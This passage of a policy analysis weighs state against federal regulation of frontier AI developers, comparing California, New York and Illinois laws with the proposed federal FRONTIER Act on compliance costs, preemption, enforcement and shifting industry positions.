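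Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, rejects the charge that such bills favor the leading developers, arguing that the meaningful restrictions fall on those developers. The argument is persuasive for SB 27, whose limits on research apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It is less persuasive for AB 1, because a developer with a $100 million budget is far smaller than OpenAI but would have much the same duties.

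SB 27's limits would start on April 1, 2027. California bills usually take effect the following January. A faster start requires a two-thirds vote or another special route, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If AB 1 passed in 2027 by an ordinary majority, SB 53's current definitions would apply until January 1, 2028.

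## Should the rules be national, state or shared?

AB 1 is a California bill, but it would affect models that people use in every state. Supporters of national rules object to a single state having that much influence. Their opponents reply that until states acted, no US law required safety protocols or incident reports. Most people in this argument now accept that large developers should have such duties, but they disagree about who should write them and whether a state may require more.

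### What differing state laws cost

In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted by WLF. Democrats who support a national law also use the word "patchwork". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasting the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork".

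State legislatures did enact almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. But only three states have frontier laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of the other AI laws in force. The cost that it could save is therefore the cost of complying with three similar laws instead of one. For a large frontier developer that already follows California's SB 53, that cost looks like this:

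| Duty | How to satisfy all three states | Extra work beyond California's law |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety protocol** | One document, as detailed as New York requires | More detail |
| **Transparency report** | One report, with risk summaries in Illinois's machine-readable format | A second file format |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | One summary each quarter | Copies to two more states |
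| **Incident report** | One report within 72 hours | An earlier deadline and copies to two more states |
| **Anonymous channel for employees** | One channel | Almost none |
| **Registration** | Separate filings in New York and Illinois | All of it |
| **Share of the regulator's costs** | Separate payments to New York and Illinois | All of it |
| **Outside audit** | One a year for Illinois, from 2028 | All of it |

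For each of the first five duties, a company can do the work once and satisfy all three states. Because the incident definitions match, it never has to work out whether an event counts in Illinois but not in California. It sends 12 quarterly summaries a year instead of four, but it should be able to send each state the same text. No state seems to forbid anything that another requires.

The audit is the only difference likely to cost much, and the accounting firm KPMG (2026) also singles it out. A national law wouldn't necessarily save that money, because the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits too.

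A developer that missed one incident deadline could also be fined up to $1 million in each of three states, or $3 million in total, and it has to keep track of three regulators that may interpret the same words differently. New York's office can add duties by regulation, and AB 1 would shorten California's deadline to 24 hours. The cost argument is therefore stronger for future rules than for current ones.

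That forecast could be wrong in either direction. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained about differences between the original California and New York bills, but New York removed most of them in March 2026. IAPP calls this the "Sacramento Effect". In *Show Your Work*, however, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urges more states to set their own standards for what counts as an adequate protocol. The center expects the resulting patchwork, or a de facto national standard, to push Congress to pass a strong law. If states followed that advice, the companies' complaint about costs would become more accurate.

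### One state's influence over the others

Writing for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses inside their borders. The White House wants a similar division. According to Just Security, state laws that require frontier developers to file reports are among the main ones the White House wants to displace.

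They are right about California's influence. Like Brookings, Dunne expects many developers to follow one standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law. But this undercuts the complaint about costs, because a company that follows one strict standard everywhere doesn't have to manage fifty separate ones.

The democratic objection, that Texans have no vote in California, is harder to answer. But Texans do elect members of Congress, who could override SB 53 and so far haven't. One of those members, the conservative Republican Chip Roy, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). His remark shows that not everyone outside California wants Congress to take over, though it doesn't amount to Texan consent to California's law.

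### Secrets and expertise

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a federal role. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thinks AI may soon require serious regulation for national security reasons. He argues that Congress should start now because only the federal government could realistically carry out that regulation, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

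Some incidents will involve classified information. If a model misbehaved during a test that used secret weapons data, most state officials would lack the clearance to read about it. That is a good reason to send reports to a federal agency, but a weak reason to stop states from receiving any, because a developer could usually give a state the date and outline of an incident and keep the secret details for federal officials.

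Bullock also expects the federal government to keep improvising if Congress doesn't pass a statute. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the order, Anthropic had no set procedure for contesting it. State laws can't prevent this kind of improvisation, so it is a strong argument for a federal law, though not for displacing the state ones.

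Bullock's main example on expertise is the Illinois audit. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives the state no explicit power to define them. He expects auditors to compete for developers' business by causing the least trouble. He also cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a protocol that describes its practices only in cursory terms. A federal agency with rulemaking power could require more detail.

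It is unclear whether the federal government would enforce national rules. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft would be "just words on paper". Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. States can also hire experts. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the author notes in Ziosi. The same notes list two other contributors who have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing for staff with the companies it oversees.

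### Speed and experiments

State legislators and their allies cite Congress's record to argue for state rules. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that when the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, state leaders feared losing the power to address AI's worst effects. Branch said in a statement quoted by Columbia Gorge News that Congress had been unable to pass meaningful protections for children online or for consumers' data. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It preferred federal rules but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

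The record supports them on speed but is little evidence about quality, since the FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than any state does. State legislatures can also be too slow. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind the three state acts, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outside verification. They said the pact would not replace state or federal action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

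Another argument for state rules is that states can try different approaches and learn from them. CSIS calls the states test beds, and Ziosi describes California's law as an experiment that can supply evidence for federal policy. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, takes a compatible view of what the rules should require. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

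So far the states' experiments have been very similar. CSIS recounts that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, as California's did for part of 2025, but both states dropped the requirement before enactment. After California settled on a milder text, other states' bills became more like it. The Illinois audit will therefore be the main difference to study. From 2028, officials can see whether auditors find violations that California misses, but they won't have an unaffected state with which to compare safety.

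The history of American electricity regulation, described in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), also supports the argument. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress acted only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. It gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left states in charge of sales to households. Lawmakers could not have divided authority this way in the 1880s, when power traveled only a few miles.

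Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt only narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, and perhaps for only two years at a time. He argues that even three years may be too long, because ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote. One weakness of the comparison is that frontier models have crossed state lines from the beginning, and Bullock accepts that the federal government would ideally be their main regulator. But the history is still a good argument for an expiration date.

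### Ceilings and gaps

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If Congress had made SB 53's incident definition a national ceiling in 2025, California could not now consider widening it in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Bullock worries that the June draft could cause the same problem. Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so a federal framework from 2026 might stay in place long after it became inadequate.

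The sponsors would answer that a modest law is better than none. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" and "only the first step", but wanted a bill that could pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes parts of the bill, but the group's president, Brad Carson, objects to its immediate, permanent preemption, especially because the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop.

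Critics also fear that federal officials might stop enforcing the law. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this, because state attorneys general who opted in could still sue. But they could not write regulations that federal officials had failed to write, or make a federal office read the reports it received. A state with its own law can write its own regulations and have its own officials read the reports.

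A report is also harder to suppress when several governments have received it, as Cruise found when federal officials had a video that California's regulators had not fully seen. But each extra recipient could leak secrets or be hacked. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised the risk to trade secrets when he criticized the June draft's data-sharing requirements. The benefit comes from having several governments read the reports, which they could do under one set of rules.

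### What each shared arrangement gives up

Shared systems are meant to separate the power to write rules from the power to read reports and enforce the rules. According to Roll Call, Representative Lori Trahan's office described the June draft this way, saying the frontier standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", while state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce them.

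| Arrangement | What it achieves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal floor** | A national minimum that any state can exceed | A single set of rules for companies |
| **Preemption matched to federal duties** | A single set of rules on the subjects Congress regulates | States' power to strengthen those rules after a new kind of incident |
| **One federal reporting point, with copies to states** | One filing and several readers | States' direct contact with the developer, and some control over secrets |
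| **Similar state laws, without Congress** | Fairly uniform rules that states can still change | Federal expertise, and any guarantee that the laws stay similar |

Bullock calls matched preemption "a very reasonable compromise", as long as Congress displaces only state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting and replaces them with strong federal ones. He thinks most AI safety advocates would support or at least tolerate this. The FRONTIER Act moved toward this compromise, but Carson's group still fears that loose drafting could extend the bill's preemption to state laws that protect patients and consumers.

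A single reporting point would remove much of the duplication in the three state laws without displacing any of them. A developer could complete one form, and a federal office could forward it immediately to Cal OES, New York and Illinois. This would not address the Illinois audit or future differences between the states. It would also depend on the federal office forwarding reports promptly, so states might want to let developers file with them directly if the federal system failed.

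### Positions that changed in 2026

OpenAI changed its position the most. In March 2025, it asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI still warned Illinois legislators about "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", PPC Land reports. She was supporting a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for mass-casualty events.

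OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Capitol News Illinois that the United States should ultimately have national standards, but that without federal action the three states were helping to create them in practice. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

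Anthropic's position changed less. It had always preferred federal legislation, but in June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law covering catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan both compromised. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, now proposes audits and incident reports. Trahan had favored stronger oversight but accepted preemption to get a federal law. She attributed that choice to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

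Trahan's compromise was unpopular with some allies. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and other local groups asked her on June 17 to reconsider. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and Bullock replied by asking which bill did.

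Labor has steadily opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. The AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* attacked the 2025 moratorium for taking away states' ability to protect workers. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the June draft a "hard no". EPIC, a privacy group, has also contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Much of the labor and consumer criticism concerns workplaces, children and civil rights, so it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on catastrophic risk.

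The White House became more worried about frontier models but continued to seek preemption of state laws. CSIS reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials considered requiring government review before release but settled for voluntary reviews.

### Facts and authority

Some of these disagreements are about facts. By the end of 2027, developers will know what their New York and Illinois filings cost, and the first Illinois audits will follow in 2028. If Congress passes a law, it will be clear within a year or two whether the Commerce Department hires qualified staff and rejects vague protocols.

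Other disagreements would remain whatever the facts. If complying with three state laws cost nothing, the White House would probably still object to them, because it regards AI development as inherently interstate and therefore a federal matter. Many state legislators would want the right to set stricter rules even if a federal agency were strict and well staffed. The two sides disagree about whether a national majority should be able to stop Californians from demanding more, and whether Californians should be able to set rules that affect everyone else.

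Anthropic and Bullock would both accept some preemption of state law in exchange for a strong enough federal law. A better bill could therefore persuade them to accept it, but probably wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the power belongs to the states.
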